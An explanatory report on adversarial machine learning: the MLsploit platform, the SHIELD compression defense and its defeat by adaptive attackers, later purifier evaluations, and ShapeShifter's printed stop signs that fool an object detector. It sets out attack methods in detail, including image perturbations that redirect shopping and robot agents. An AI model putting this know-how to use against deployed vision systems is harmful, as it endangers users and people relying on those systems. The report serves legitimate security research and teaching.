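# MLsploit, Polo Chau and the Intel–Georgia Tech research on adversarial machine learning

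## What is MLsploit, who built it, and how does it work?

MLsploit is an open-source web platform for attacking machine-learning models and testing defenses. Without writing code, users can upload a file, choose what the platform should do to it, and see how a model classifies the result. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and the chipmaker Intel built it at a research center that Intel funded. They showed it in 2019, first in Singapore at the security conference Black Hat Asia and then in Anchorage at KDD, a large conference on data mining. Polo Chau, a Georgia Tech computer scientist, was one of the center's four faculty members. His group also wrote several papers with Intel researchers on how to fool image-recognition models and how to protect them, and the platform includes modules based on two of those papers.

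### Adversarial examples

MLsploit belongs to the field of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can make a model fail on purpose. The field centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong. Das, Li and colleagues use the best-known example in their teaching slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning with MLsploit*. It comes from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an image classifier labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow's team then added a pattern of noise, called a perturbation, scaled down by a factor of .007 so that a person would not notice it. The classifier labeled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

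An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label except "panda". A targeted attack, which is usually harder, succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "gibbon". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The noise in the panda picture looks random but is not. A classifier is a long formula that turns pixel values into a score for each label. During training, engineers track its error with a number called the loss, L, which is small when the right label gets a high score. Calculus gives, for every pixel, the rate at which L would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the full list of these rates is the gradient. Training uses the gradient for the model's internal weights, to push the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient for the pixels, and pushes the loss up. Goodfellow's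 recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and ε the size of the step. The attack makes each pixel value brighter or darker by ε, whichever raises the loss. These small changes add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at .007 the loss rises by about 1,054 times the average absolute value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with "gibbon" and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the wrong label. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

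All of this requires access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker has that access and full knowledge of any defense, a gray-box attacker has part of this, and a black-box attacker cannot see the internals. Papers define these terms differently, so a success rate against "gray-box" attacks means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had. A black-box attacker can still, for example, make adversarial examples on their own model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target model. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it, so a defense can stop every attacker who is unaware of it and still fail against an adaptive one.

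### The Intel center at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech announced the Intel Science and Technology Center for Adversary-Resilient Security Analytics (ISTC-ARSA) on October 31, 2016, with a $1.5 million gift from Intel. The center focused on malware detection and threat analysis. Its founders had two threats in mind. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, someone looks for blind spots in the finished model. If a detector reacts to unusually heavy traffic, for example, the attacker sends less of it over a longer period. Wenke Lee, the center's principal investigator, pointed out that guarding against one kind of attack can expose a model to the other. Frequent updates give evaders less time to probe a model but give poisoners more chances to tamper with its training data.

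Lee was a specialist in intrusion detection and co-directed the institute that housed the center. Taesoo Kim, a systems-security researcher, was to lead development of the MLsploit toolkit. Chau was to lead work on countermeasures, mainly an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, for example by majority vote. Le Song was to lead the theoretical work. Six graduate students, three from security and three from machine learning, were to assist them. ISTC-ARSA scheduled its first annual retreat with Intel Labs for June 2017 in Atlanta.

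Intel's products were part of the plan from the start. Two of the five projects on ISTC-ARSA's list use features of Intel processors. One explores Intel PT, which records the path a program takes as it runs, and the other Intel SGX, which shields a region of memory from the rest of the machine. The same list describes MLsploit as a framework for malware analysis. The 2016 announcement promised four functions for MLsploit, and the 2019 version implemented some more fully than others.

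| Promised in 2016 | Shown in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Automated evasion attacks that make malware behave like legitimate software | Modules for evading Android, Linux and Windows malware detectors |
| Noise in malware behavior, to pollute the data that comes from it | No module with this purpose on the project's list |
| "Feature deletion", to make learning algorithms more resilient | No module with this purpose on the project's list |
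| An online ensemble framework as a major countermeasure | Several models working together inside two modules (SHIELD and SGX), but no general framework |

The attacks on detectors were built roughly as planned, but the defenses were narrower than planned. Attacks on image classifiers, which were not in the plan, became a large part of the platform.

*MLsploit* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2019), the short abstract that accompanied the KDD demonstration, has 17 authors, eleven from Georgia Tech and six from Intel. The first author is Nilaksh Das, a doctoral student whom Chau advised. Chau, Kim and Lee are listed last, as senior researchers often are, and Song is not listed. The six from Intel are Evan Yang, Li Chen, Michael Kounavis, Ravi Sahita, David Durham and Scott Buck. Cory Cornelius and Jason Martin, two other Intel researchers often mentioned with Chau, are not among the authors, and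 their joint work with him is in separate papers. According to the publication list on MLsploit's project site, both men wrote the 2018 stop-sign paper *ShapeShifter* with Chau and Shang-Tse Chen, and Cornelius was first author of a 2019 re-test of SHIELD, the group's image defense. The list also includes a forerunner of the platform, ADAGIO, a 2018 tool by Das, Chau and others for interactive experiments with attacks on audio.

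### From upload to result

MLsploit users see only the web portal, which shows their files on the left and their pipelines on the right. A pipeline is a chain of operations that the user has put together, each with its settings. The user selects some files and presses "Run" beside a pipeline. Results from earlier runs stay on the screen, so new results appear next to old ones. Das and colleagues summarize the process as uploading samples, applying research functions and comparing results.

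The portal gets its data from a REST API, a service that other programs can call with ordinary HTTP requests. A researcher who wants to run a hundred experiments can skip the portal and send the requests from a script. According to MLsploit's API documentation, a module contains one or more functions, such as a particular attack. A task is one function plus the settings the user chose for it, and a pipeline is an ordered list of tasks. A run combines a pipeline with a set of input files. A job then holds the output of every task in that run, so the user can inspect the intermediate results as well as the final one.

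Once a run exists, a job scheduler starts the work on machine instances separate from the portal. Each research module runs in its own Docker container, a package that holds a program together with all the software it needs. Research code often depends on one old version of a library, so two programs may not work on the same computer. Containers let them run side by side, even in different programming languages, as long as each takes in files and settings and returns files in the agreed form. The team gave people who write modules in Python a small library that fetches the input files and settings from the platform, so they can concentrate on the attack or defense.

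The following example and its results are invented. A student uploads the panda photograph and builds a pipeline of three tasks: an FGSM attack with ε at .007, then JPEG compression as a defense, then an image classifier. The attack produces a picture that looks unchanged, and the compression blurs it slightly. The classifier labels it "panda" because the compression has removed enough of the noise. The student raises ε to .03, changes nothing else and runs the pipeline again, and this time the label is "gibbon". The student can now look for the attack strength at which the defense fails.

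In this example, the attack computes its noise for the classifier alone, and the compression comes afterwards. The student has therefore measured how well the defense works against an attacker who did not know about it. An adaptive attacker would account for the compression when computing the noise, so the student can infer little about that case from the threshold.

People can use the MLsploit portal without writing code, but others have to install the platform and write its modules. The teaching slides give a single Docker command for the installation, and an administrator adds a module with one more command that points to the module's code. The documentation has the service run on the installer's own machine, so the platform the team calls "cloud-based" may be running on a computer nearby.

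### The modules

MLsploit's site lists eight modules, five of which appear in the KDD abstract: AVPass, Barnum, ELF, PE and SHIELD. Most concern malware. AVPass, which Kim's group presented in 2017, works out what an Android antivirus program looks for and tests whether an altered app gets past it. The ELF module, named after the file format of Linux programs, trains malware classifiers with five learning algorithms and tests how well they classify altered samples. The PE module does similar work for Windows programs, and the network module pairs a model that detects intrusions in network traffic with attempts to evade it.

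Barnum is purely a defense. Carter Yagemann, Salmin Sultana, Li Chen and Lee built it to catch malicious documents that take over the program that opens them. A deep-learning model learns how a document reader normally behaves, using the processor's record of which instructions ran, and then flags runs that depart from that pattern. MLsploit's tutorial page describes Barnum as an offline system, meaning that it analyzes the record after the program has run.

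The two image modules come from Chau's group. SHIELD compresses images as JPEGs to remove perturbations, and ShapeShifter makes stop signs that an object detector (a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names it) misidentifies. The SHIELD module also includes other people's methods, so users can test them against each other. Its attacks include FGSM, DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Carlini-Wagner, which balances the size of the change against the chance of success. Its defenses include plain JPEG compression, SHIELD's randomized version of it, and two ways of smoothing an image.

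Unlike the other modules, the SGX module protects a model by hiding it. SGX sets aside an enclave, a region of memory designed to be unreadable by other software on the same computer, even if an intruder controls that computer. The module loads the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the enclave and decrypts them only there. This keeps both private, but an attacker can still learn about the model from its answers. Someone who sends in thousands of inputs and notes each label can gradually trace the decision boundary, the line at which the label flips, and then build a copy of the model to attack.

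To make the model harder to copy, the module keeps several classifiers inside the enclave and picks one at random to answer each query. The classifiers disagree near the boundary, so the attacker collects answers based on several different boundaries and builds an inaccurate copy. The random choice happens in protected memory, where the attacker can't see it. This method lowers accuracy for honest users to roughly the average of the classifiers. If three classifiers were right 90%, 92% and 94% of the time, users would get about 92% accuracy, less than from the best one alone. A majority vote among the three might be more accurate, but it would give the attacker a single fixed boundary to copy.

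It is unclear how much protection this provides. An attacker might send the same input many times and tally the outputs, which would recover some of the information the randomness hides. An adversarial example that transfers to all the classifiers also works no matter which one is used. The tutorial page describes the idea but gives no measurements of either problem.

### What the platform amounted to

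The evidence for MLsploit itself is thin. The KDD abstract, which accompanied a live demonstration, contains no experiment or user study, so it doesn't show whether people test models faster with the platform than with ordinary code or understand attacks better afterwards. Some modules have evidence of their own, but a good result for SHIELD or Barnum supports only that method.

Das and colleagues call MLsploit "the first user-friendly, cloud-based system" of its kind. The claim to be first depends on "user-friendly" and "cloud-based", because programmers already had good libraries of attacks: CleverHans (2016), Foolbox (2017) and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (2018). With any of these, they could attack a model in a few lines of Python. MLsploit added a browser interface, stored results and a mixture of malware detectors and image classifiers. These additions are useful for a class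 or a quick comparison, but researchers who code every day had less reason to switch.

Das had a larger aim for MLsploit, which he described in *MLsploit Tackles Machine Learning Security with a Cloud-based Platform*, a Georgia Tech news item from July 2019, as "a collection of all the literature in the adversarial ML space". That would have required outsiders to contribute modules steadily, and there is little sign that they did. The four featured modules that have a published paper all come from the center's own researchers. In March 2026 MLsploit's GitHub account had eight public repositories, including the API, the tutorial and a "hello world" template for new modules. The API's repository has two contributors and no published release. The newest item on ISTC-ARSA's home page in August 2026 was still Yagemann's (2019) announcement that KDD had accepted the MLsploit abstract.

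Others have since built lighter tools for the same kind of demonstration. TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool* (2020) introduced adversarial.js, by Kenny Song of the University of Tokyo, which runs entirely in a web page and needs no server. *AdvEx*, a University of Waterloo thesis by You, presents an interactive visual tool for exploring evasion attacks on image classifiers. Much security testing has also moved to language models. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, two open-source tools in use in 2025 and 2026, send prompts to these models and assess the replies. MLsploit's site features no module for language models.

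MLsploit did last in Lee's own teaching. He runs CS 6264, a graduate course on information security that Georgia Tech offers online, and its students were using the platform by 2020. On *CS-6264*, a page of student reviews, one student from the first class recalled using it to build a model that could detect an unknown malware sample. Another said the machine-learning project took about 30 hours and complained of technical problems. In his thesis proposal, *Understanding, Fortifying and Democratizing AI Security*, Das (2021) wrote that the group's tools were "becoming available to thousands of students". That is his own estimate, and it may include students who never used the tools.

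The platform was still in the course four years later. The 2022 and 2025 syllabi for Georgia Tech's *Information Security Lab* contain the same final project, worth 10% of the grade. Students build a model that detects abnormal sequences of system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), use MLsploit to demonstrate evasion attacks on it, improve the model, and show that MLsploit's existing attacks no longer work. The exercise is sensible for a ten-day assignment, but a student can pass with a model that would fail against a new attack.

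Georgia Tech's *CS6264 Syllabus* (2026) still suggests a project in which students use "an evaluation system" to generate evasion attacks, but it no longer names MLsploit. Unlike the older syllabuses, it does not describe the seven projects individually, so the course may well still use the platform.

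## Did the team's image-compression defense hold up?

SHIELD, the compression module in MLsploit, held up well against attackers who did not know about it but badly against attackers who did. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) presented the defense at KDD. Two of its eight authors, Li Chen and Michael Kounavis, worked at Intel. A year later Cornelius, who had not worked on the original, led a re-test with five of the eight that found the weakness.

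### How SHIELD cleans an image

An attacker who wants to hide a perturbation usually makes it fine-grained, and JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail. Das and colleagues reasoned that compressing an image before classifying it would remove much of the attack.

JPEG first separates brightness from color and stores the color at a lower resolution. It then cuts the picture into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, with one number for the strength of each. Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantization, where JPEG divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. Step sizes are larger for fine patterns, which people barely notice, and grow as the user lowers the quality setting from 100 towards 1.

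Suppose a pattern has strength 44 and the step size is 20 (the numbers are invented). Dividing gives 2.2, which rounds to 2, so the decompressed image has strength 40. If the attacker's noise raises the strength to 47, the result is 2.35, which also rounds to 2, so compression removes the noise. But if the noise raises the strength to 51, the result is 2.55, which rounds to 3. The decompressed strength is then 60, so compression has turned a change of 7 into a change of 20. Quantization therefore erases noise chosen without regard to the rounding, but an attacker who accounts for the rounding can sometimes exploit it.

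Compression at quality 20 also lowered the accuracy of the team's classifier on unaltered photographs from 75.59% to 67.72%, because the network had learned from clean pictures and heavy compression leaves visible artifacts. The team's remedy was "vaccination", or retraining the network on compressed images. They retrained four copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one at each quality of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Vaccination raised accuracy against strong perturbations by more than 7 percentage points.

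SHIELD then compresses each 8×8 block at a quality chosen at random from the same four values, so the attacker cannot predict how much any block will lose. Lower quality removes more noise but also more of the picture. The four vaccinated models classify the result by majority vote. The team also tried eight models casting 64 votes in total, which raised accuracy under a moderate FGSM attack only from 59.29% to 60.13%.

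### The 2018 results

The team tested SHIELD on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the accuracy under four attacks. I-FGSM applies FGSM in several steps, and both attacks used a step size ε of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Attack | No defense | Plain JPEG, best quality setting | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 74.95% | 72.11% |
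| DeepFool | 9.78% | 74.41% | 71.88% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.29% | 74.43% | 71.85% |
| I-FGSM | 7.49% | 62.52% | 65.63% |
| FGSM | 18.40% | 55.81% | 59.29% |

The team's main claim in the abstract is that its methods "eliminate up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks". These percentages match the shares of lost accuracy that the defenses recovered. DeepFool lowered the undefended model's accuracy from 75.59% to 9.78%, a loss of 65.81 points. SHIELD raised accuracy to 71.88%, recovering 62.10 points, or 94% of the loss. Plain JPEG compression recovered 64.63 points, or 98%, so the higher figure belongs to plain JPEG and not to SHIELD.

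Plain JPEG did this at quality 100, the setting that alters an image least. DeepFool stops as soon as the label flips, so its images sit just across the decision boundary and almost any disturbance pushes them back. A simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, recovered 92%. The headline result therefore depends a good deal on how fragile DeepFool's images are. SHIELD's extra components helped only against the two FGSM attacks, whose perturbations were more than 20 times as large. SHIELD recovered 85% and 71% of the accuracy lost to those attacks, compared with 81% and 65% for the best plain JPEG.

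These attackers computed their noise on the original network, without compression, and were not trying to beat SHIELD. In the plain JPEG test, they had all the weights of the network they were attacking but did not know that compression came first, which the team called gray-box. In the SHIELD test, they also lacked the weights of the vaccinated models, which the team called black-box. Das and colleagues knew of two published ways to attack through compression, including a differentiable approximation of JPEG by Richard Shin and Dawn Song. Das's team did not try this method. They described its results, on 1,000 images, as preliminary and thought it unclear whether it would work against SHIELD's randomness.

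Speed was a large part of the appeal for Intel. On a desktop computer, JPEG took at most 107 seconds to process all 50,000 images, at least 14 times faster than the median filter. Intel's Quick Sync Video, which handles video on many of its processors, compressed them up to 24 times faster than the software versions. The team was considering real-time uses such as self-driving cars, and reported discussions with several Intel product groups. They also wrote that their approach "is not a panacea" and that they did not intend it to be used alone.

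### An attacker who knows about the compression

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, ran the missing test. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and keeps the total change within a limit:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ − α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, t)))

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, t is the label the attacker wants, α is the step size, and L is the loss for that label. Each step lowers L, as in targeted FGSM. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or out of the valid range. The attack starts from a random point within the ε limit.

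PGD needs gradients, but the rounding in image compression makes them zero almost everywhere. Both 2.20 and 2.21 round to 2, for example, so a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing after compression. Researchers call this gradient masking when the defense hides the gradient but leaves the model's weakness in place. An attacker can get around it by computing the gradient with a smooth substitute for the rounding, then using the resulting image against the real defense.

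SHIELD had three obstacles of this kind, and Cornelius and colleagues found a substitute for each. They replaced the compression with Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG. The majority vote also jumps abruptly, so they averaged the four models' raw scores instead. In place of the random compression qualities, they compressed the whole image at qualities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and averaged over those as well. Each step combined 16 scores, one for each pairing of model and quality. Noise that works on average across all 16 is likely to still work against whatever mixture SHIELD draws.

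They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. The target was always the label to which the ensemble gave the lowest probability, which should be the hardest to reach. They also built a second ensemble by training four models from scratch on compressed images, rather than starting all four from the same pretrained network.

| What the attacker knows | Ensemble | Targeted success | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
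|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Original | 64.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Everything | From scratch | 48.9% | 77.0% | 2.2% |
| The defense, but no weights | Original | 0% | 63.3% | 21.4% to 30.3% |
| The type of network only | Original | 0% | 63.3% | 38.1% |
| The type of network only | From scratch | 0% | 77.0% | 42.3% |

An attacker with full knowledge reduced SHIELD's accuracy to about 2%. Of the 1,000 altered images, the original ensemble gave 643 the attacker's chosen label, 340 another wrong label and 17 the right one. The ensemble trained from scratch gave 489 the chosen label, 489 another wrong label and 22 the right one. Cornelius and colleagues concluded that training from scratch makes SHIELD more robust. This is true for targeted attacks, but the training mostly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label the model gave. The number of images given the chosen label fell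 by 154, while the number given other wrong labels rose by 149 and the number labeled correctly rose by only five.

Whether that matters depends on the use. Cornelius and colleagues give the example of a login system. An attacker who wants to pass as a particular user needs a targeted attack, but one who only wants to get in as any authorized user may not. If the system only has to recognize something reliably, an accuracy of 2.2% is a failure regardless of which wrong answers it gives.

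They attribute the lower success of targeted attacks to the from-scratch models resembling each other less. An attack on an ensemble has to fool several models at once, which is easier if noise made for one also fools the rest. An attacker who had the weights of just one of the original four models could reduce the ensemble's accuracy to 20.3%. To measure resemblance, they put each model's weights into one long list and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.64 between the retrained models, which share an ancestor, and 0.42 between those trained from scratch.

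The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The from-scratch ensemble was also much more accurate without any attack (77.0% against 63.3%), so the two differed in more than similarity. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. A stronger test would compare several ensembles that are equally accurate but differ in similarity. Cornelius and colleagues suggest building low similarity into training, but did not try it.

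An attacker who knows the defense but not the model's weights is probably the most realistic case. Companies often start from a public network design and keep their own weights secret, and an attacker can guess at JPEG because the list of known defenses is short. This attacker had to train substitute models and hope that attacks built on them would also work on the real model. The team used the from-scratch ensemble for this test. The attacker got the model to output the chosen label 0% of the time, though Cornelius and colleagues expected better transfer methods, or attacks that send the model many queries, to raise that rate. Accuracy still fell from 63.3% without an attack to 30.3% with one substitute model and 21.4% with four.

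### The cropping error

Cornelius also found a mistake in the original evaluation. His adversarial images failed against the SHIELD code that the team had released, but worked against another implementation with the same compression and models. He discovered that the released code also cropped each image to its center before classifying it. Engineers often crop images this way during training to focus the model on the main object, but they normally turn cropping off for testing. The team had left it on. When Cornelius disabled it, his images fooled the released version too.

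The 2018 attacks computed their noise without accounting for the cropping, so the published results measured the combined effect of compression and cropping. Further experiments showed that the cropping "contributes significantly to the reported robustness", although the appraisal gives no figure. This is probably because the attacks tune their noise to the full image, and cropping removes part of that noise and shifts the rest. But an adaptive attacker can include cropping in the gradient computation more easily than JPEG compression, because cropping involves no rounding.

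This is one reason not to subtract one paper's figures from the other's. The appraisal left out the cropping, and SHIELD's accuracy on unattacked images was 63.3%, compared with 72.11% in 2018. The appraisal also allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255, while the 2018 FGSM tests stopped at 8 and DeepFool's changes were smaller still. Under these conditions, even an attacker who knew only the type of network, roughly what the 2018 attacker knew, reduced accuracy to 38.1%. The fall from 63.3% to 1.7% is clearer evidence against SHIELD, because both numbers come from the same setup. MLsploit's course page still advertises the 94% and 98% without the appraisal's results.

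### Cleaning the input in 2025 and 2026

Later tests of JPEG gave similar results. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied plain JPEG compression to images before an ImageNet classifier saw them, and measured 70.3% accuracy without an attack. An attacker who ignored the compression and could change pixels by up to 4 out of 255 lowered accuracy only to 65.7%. When the researchers trained a small network to imitate JPEG and computed the attack's gradients through it, accuracy fell to 5.2%. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, half the limit Cornelius and colleagues had allowed, it fell to 0.24%.

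Even computing the gradient as if JPEG did nothing was enough to reduce accuracy to 18.7% at the smaller limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to JPEG changing a clean image so little that ignoring the compression is a fair approximation.

Researchers now also test JPEG compression as a defense for AI agents that look at a screen and act on it. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, altered one product photo in a web shop so that a shopping agent would choose that product out of five. The attack worked 93.3% of the time on the model Qwen3-VL. Compression at quality 75 cut this to 21.6%, about the rate expected from random choice, but success rose to 53.3% when the attack took JPEG into account. In *DRIFT* (2026), which tested models that control robots, JPEG at quality 50 held the attack to 2%. An adaptive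 version reached 28.7%, still far below its success without the defense. In both studies, compression reduced attack success even when the attack was adapted to it, but the size of the reduction varied a lot between tasks.

Räber and colleagues got better results with compression programs that use neural networks. Some of these programs aim for realistic images, so they replace discarded detail, such as the texture of leaves, with plausible new detail. With pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, the realistic setting of one such program, CRDR, kept 34.5% accuracy under its strongest adaptive attack, and the less realistic setting kept 16.3%. The same group had been more optimistic about this kind of compression a few months earlier, in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), but now found shortcomings in those tests.

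Gradient masking can make a program look far more robust than it is. Hyperprior, one of the programs the team tested, kept 78.8% accuracy when the attack used its true gradients but under 1% when the attack used gradients from an imitation. Replacing the true gradients with random noise made little difference, so they contained almost no useful information. The team argues that CRDR's robustness is real, because true gradients worked about as well against it as any substitute. But that robustness is limited, since most of the team's attacks ran for only 10 steps, and with 400 steps, accuracy in the realistic setting fell from 36.1% to 19.2% on a sample of 5,000 images.

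Diffusion purifiers go further than compression by adding random noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then using an image-generating model to remove the noise step by step. In its original test, DiffPure, the best known, had 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. That test used an approximate gradient because an exact one has to pass through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reduced the memory needed by saving the intermediate images and recomputing the steps one at a time. With exact gradients, accuracy fell to 45.7%, and to 42.8% when they averaged 50 cleanings of each image.

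Other tests are harsher. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that reached 16.8% by controlling the purifier's randomness. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu point out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one random cleaning fails, and conclude that the defense "collapses". They also designed broad, smooth perturbations that a denoiser has trouble telling apart from the picture. In *TARO* (2026), these perturbations brought two standard purifiers to 0.0%, although the paper's own newer purifier did substantially better.

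Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) published the newest comparison of JPEG and diffusion defenses, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They attacked a shopping agent by visibly altering one product photo, changing pixel values by up to 64 out of 255. Their weaker attacker didn't know the defense but had prepared some of the perturbations to survive the compression and resizing that websites routinely apply. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent was right on 40.0% of 60 pages against this attacker and 8.3% against one who knew the defense. With DC-4, a fast diffusion purifier, its accuracy was 87.5% against the weaker attacker and 57.5% against the stronger one. A version of DC-4 that adds more noise raised those figures to 89.2% and 80.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by about 5 points instead of 3.

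Lin and colleagues treat the figures for attackers who know the defense as upper bounds, because a longer attack might do better. When they tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, DC-4 lost another 2.5 points and a simpler diffusion purifier lost 15.

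## How did a printed stop sign fool an object detector?

The attacks on SHIELD all changed image files directly. An attacker usually can't reach the files inside a car, but can change what its camera films. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tried this with stop signs. They computed a pattern for each sign, printed the result and filmed it from a moving car. Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time, recognized the altered signs as stop signs in one video frame out of 1,217, but recognized an ordinary stop sign beside them in every frame.

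### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, but a detector first has to find the objects. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the work into two stages. The first stage lays a grid over the image, typically with about 2,400 positions, and places nine boxes of different sizes and proportions at each. It scores each of these roughly 21,600 boxes by how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts its edges. It then discards boxes, mainly those that overlap a higher-scoring one, until about 300 "region proposals" remain. The second stage labels each region and adjusts its box again.

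Several of these regions can cover the same stop sign, some tightly and some with a lot of background. The detector finds the sign if the second stage confidently labels even one of them "stop sign", so the attacker has to mislead the second stage on all of them.

In October 2017 it was not clear that a printed stop sign could fool an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested altered signs made by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues. Evtimov's team had cropped the signs out of their pictures and given them to a classifier, which misclassified them. The detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO recognized the same signs without difficulty. The paper argues that a detector draws its own, slightly inaccurate box, so the attacker cannot know exactly how the pattern will be positioned inside it. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool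 Detectors* (2017) presented stop signs that Faster R-CNN did miss. Chen and colleagues objected that the changes were very large, and that the signs stood out so little from their background that even people had trouble seeing them.

### Computing a pattern that survives the camera

A printed pattern also has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and despite the imperfections of the printer and camera. Noise computed for one photograph depends on exact pixel values and usually fails when they change.

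ShapeShifter deals with this through Expectation over Transformation, a method from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). At each step, the attacker simulates many views of the object, with random rotations, sizes and lighting, and averages the gradient over them. The re-test of SHIELD averaged over compression qualities for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The classifier gave another wrong label in 16 and recognized a turtle in two. They also found that a pattern generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of conditions.

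Chen and colleagues extended the averaging to the detector's regions. They searched for the altered sign s that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E[(1/m) Σᵢ L(rᵢ, t)] + c · ‖s − s₀‖²

Here t is the label the attacker wants, such as "person", and rᵢ is one of the m regions that the first stage proposes. The loss L(rᵢ, t) is small when the second stage confidently gives that region the label t. E is the average over random background photographs and random positions, rotations and sizes of the sign. The last term is a penalty, the sum of the squared pixel differences between the altered sign s and an ordinary sign s₀. The constant c sets the penalty's weight, so a smaller c allows a more conspicuous pattern that works under more conditions.

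Suppose three regions have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The average is 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from the third region, where the detector still finds a stop sign, so the attack can lower the average most by reducing that region's loss.

Pruning boxes is not differentiable, like rounding in JPEG, because each box is either kept or discarded. To get around this, Chen and colleagues ran the first stage at each step, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and updated the sign using the gradient through the second stage alone. This ignores how a change to the sign would move the boxes, and their only justification is that the method worked.

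The penalty was also a poor measure of what people notice. When c was low enough to produce a robust pattern, people had trouble recognizing the signs. People are more sensitive to color changes on light surfaces, so the team left the white lettering alone and changed only the red part. This kept the word "STOP" legible and let them make larger changes around it.

### The indoor test

The team attacked a publicly available version of Faster R-CNN trained on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 classes of everyday objects. They designed one sign to pass as a person, one to pass as a sports ball, and one for an untargeted attack. They chose those two classes because the objects are roughly similar to stop signs in size and shape. They made a "high-confidence" version of each sign, with a smaller c, and a less conspicuous "low-confidence" version.

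They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off center. A targeted attack succeeded if the chosen label had the highest confidence, and any label below 30% confidence counted as no detection. The last column of the table includes every photograph in which "stop sign" was not the top result.

| Sign | Version | Chosen label | Anything but "stop sign" |
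|---|---|---|---|
| Person | High-confidence | 87% | 93% |
| Person | Low-confidence | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | High-confidence | 40% | 93% |
| Sports ball | Low-confidence | 27% | 53% |
| Untargeted | High-confidence | no chosen label | 73% |
| Untargeted | Low-confidence | no chosen label | 53% |

The high-confidence sports-ball sign was as effective as the person sign at keeping the detector from recognizing a stop sign, but the detector labeled it "cake" in eight of the 15 photographs. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the detector recognized all three high-confidence signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues attributed this to their simulation, which did not include the distortion caused by a steep viewing angle. They took only one photograph of each sign at that angle, from five feet away, so the test provides little evidence about steep angles at longer range.

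The researchers used a confidence cutoff of 30% instead of the software's default of 50%, and describe this as stricter on themselves. It is stricter for making a sign disappear, because even a low-confidence "stop sign" counts against the attack, but it is more lenient for the targeted result. Four of the 13 "person" detections had a confidence between 41% and 49%, so the success rate would have been 60% at the default cutoff. Counting only the top label also leaves out some failures. The detector found a stop sign in three of the 15 photographs of the person sign, although "person" scored higher in two of them, so a car that brakes for any stop sign above the cutoff would have had three chances to brake.

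### The drive-by test

For the outdoor test, the team put each high-confidence sign in a parking lot beside a real stop sign they had bought. They drove towards the two signs from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour, filming with an iPhone on the windshield, and later ran every frame through the detector.

| Sign | Frames | Chosen label | Other label | No detection | "Stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
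| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | no chosen label | 6 ("bird") | 361 | 0 |

In one of the 161 sports-ball frames, the detector also reported an apple.

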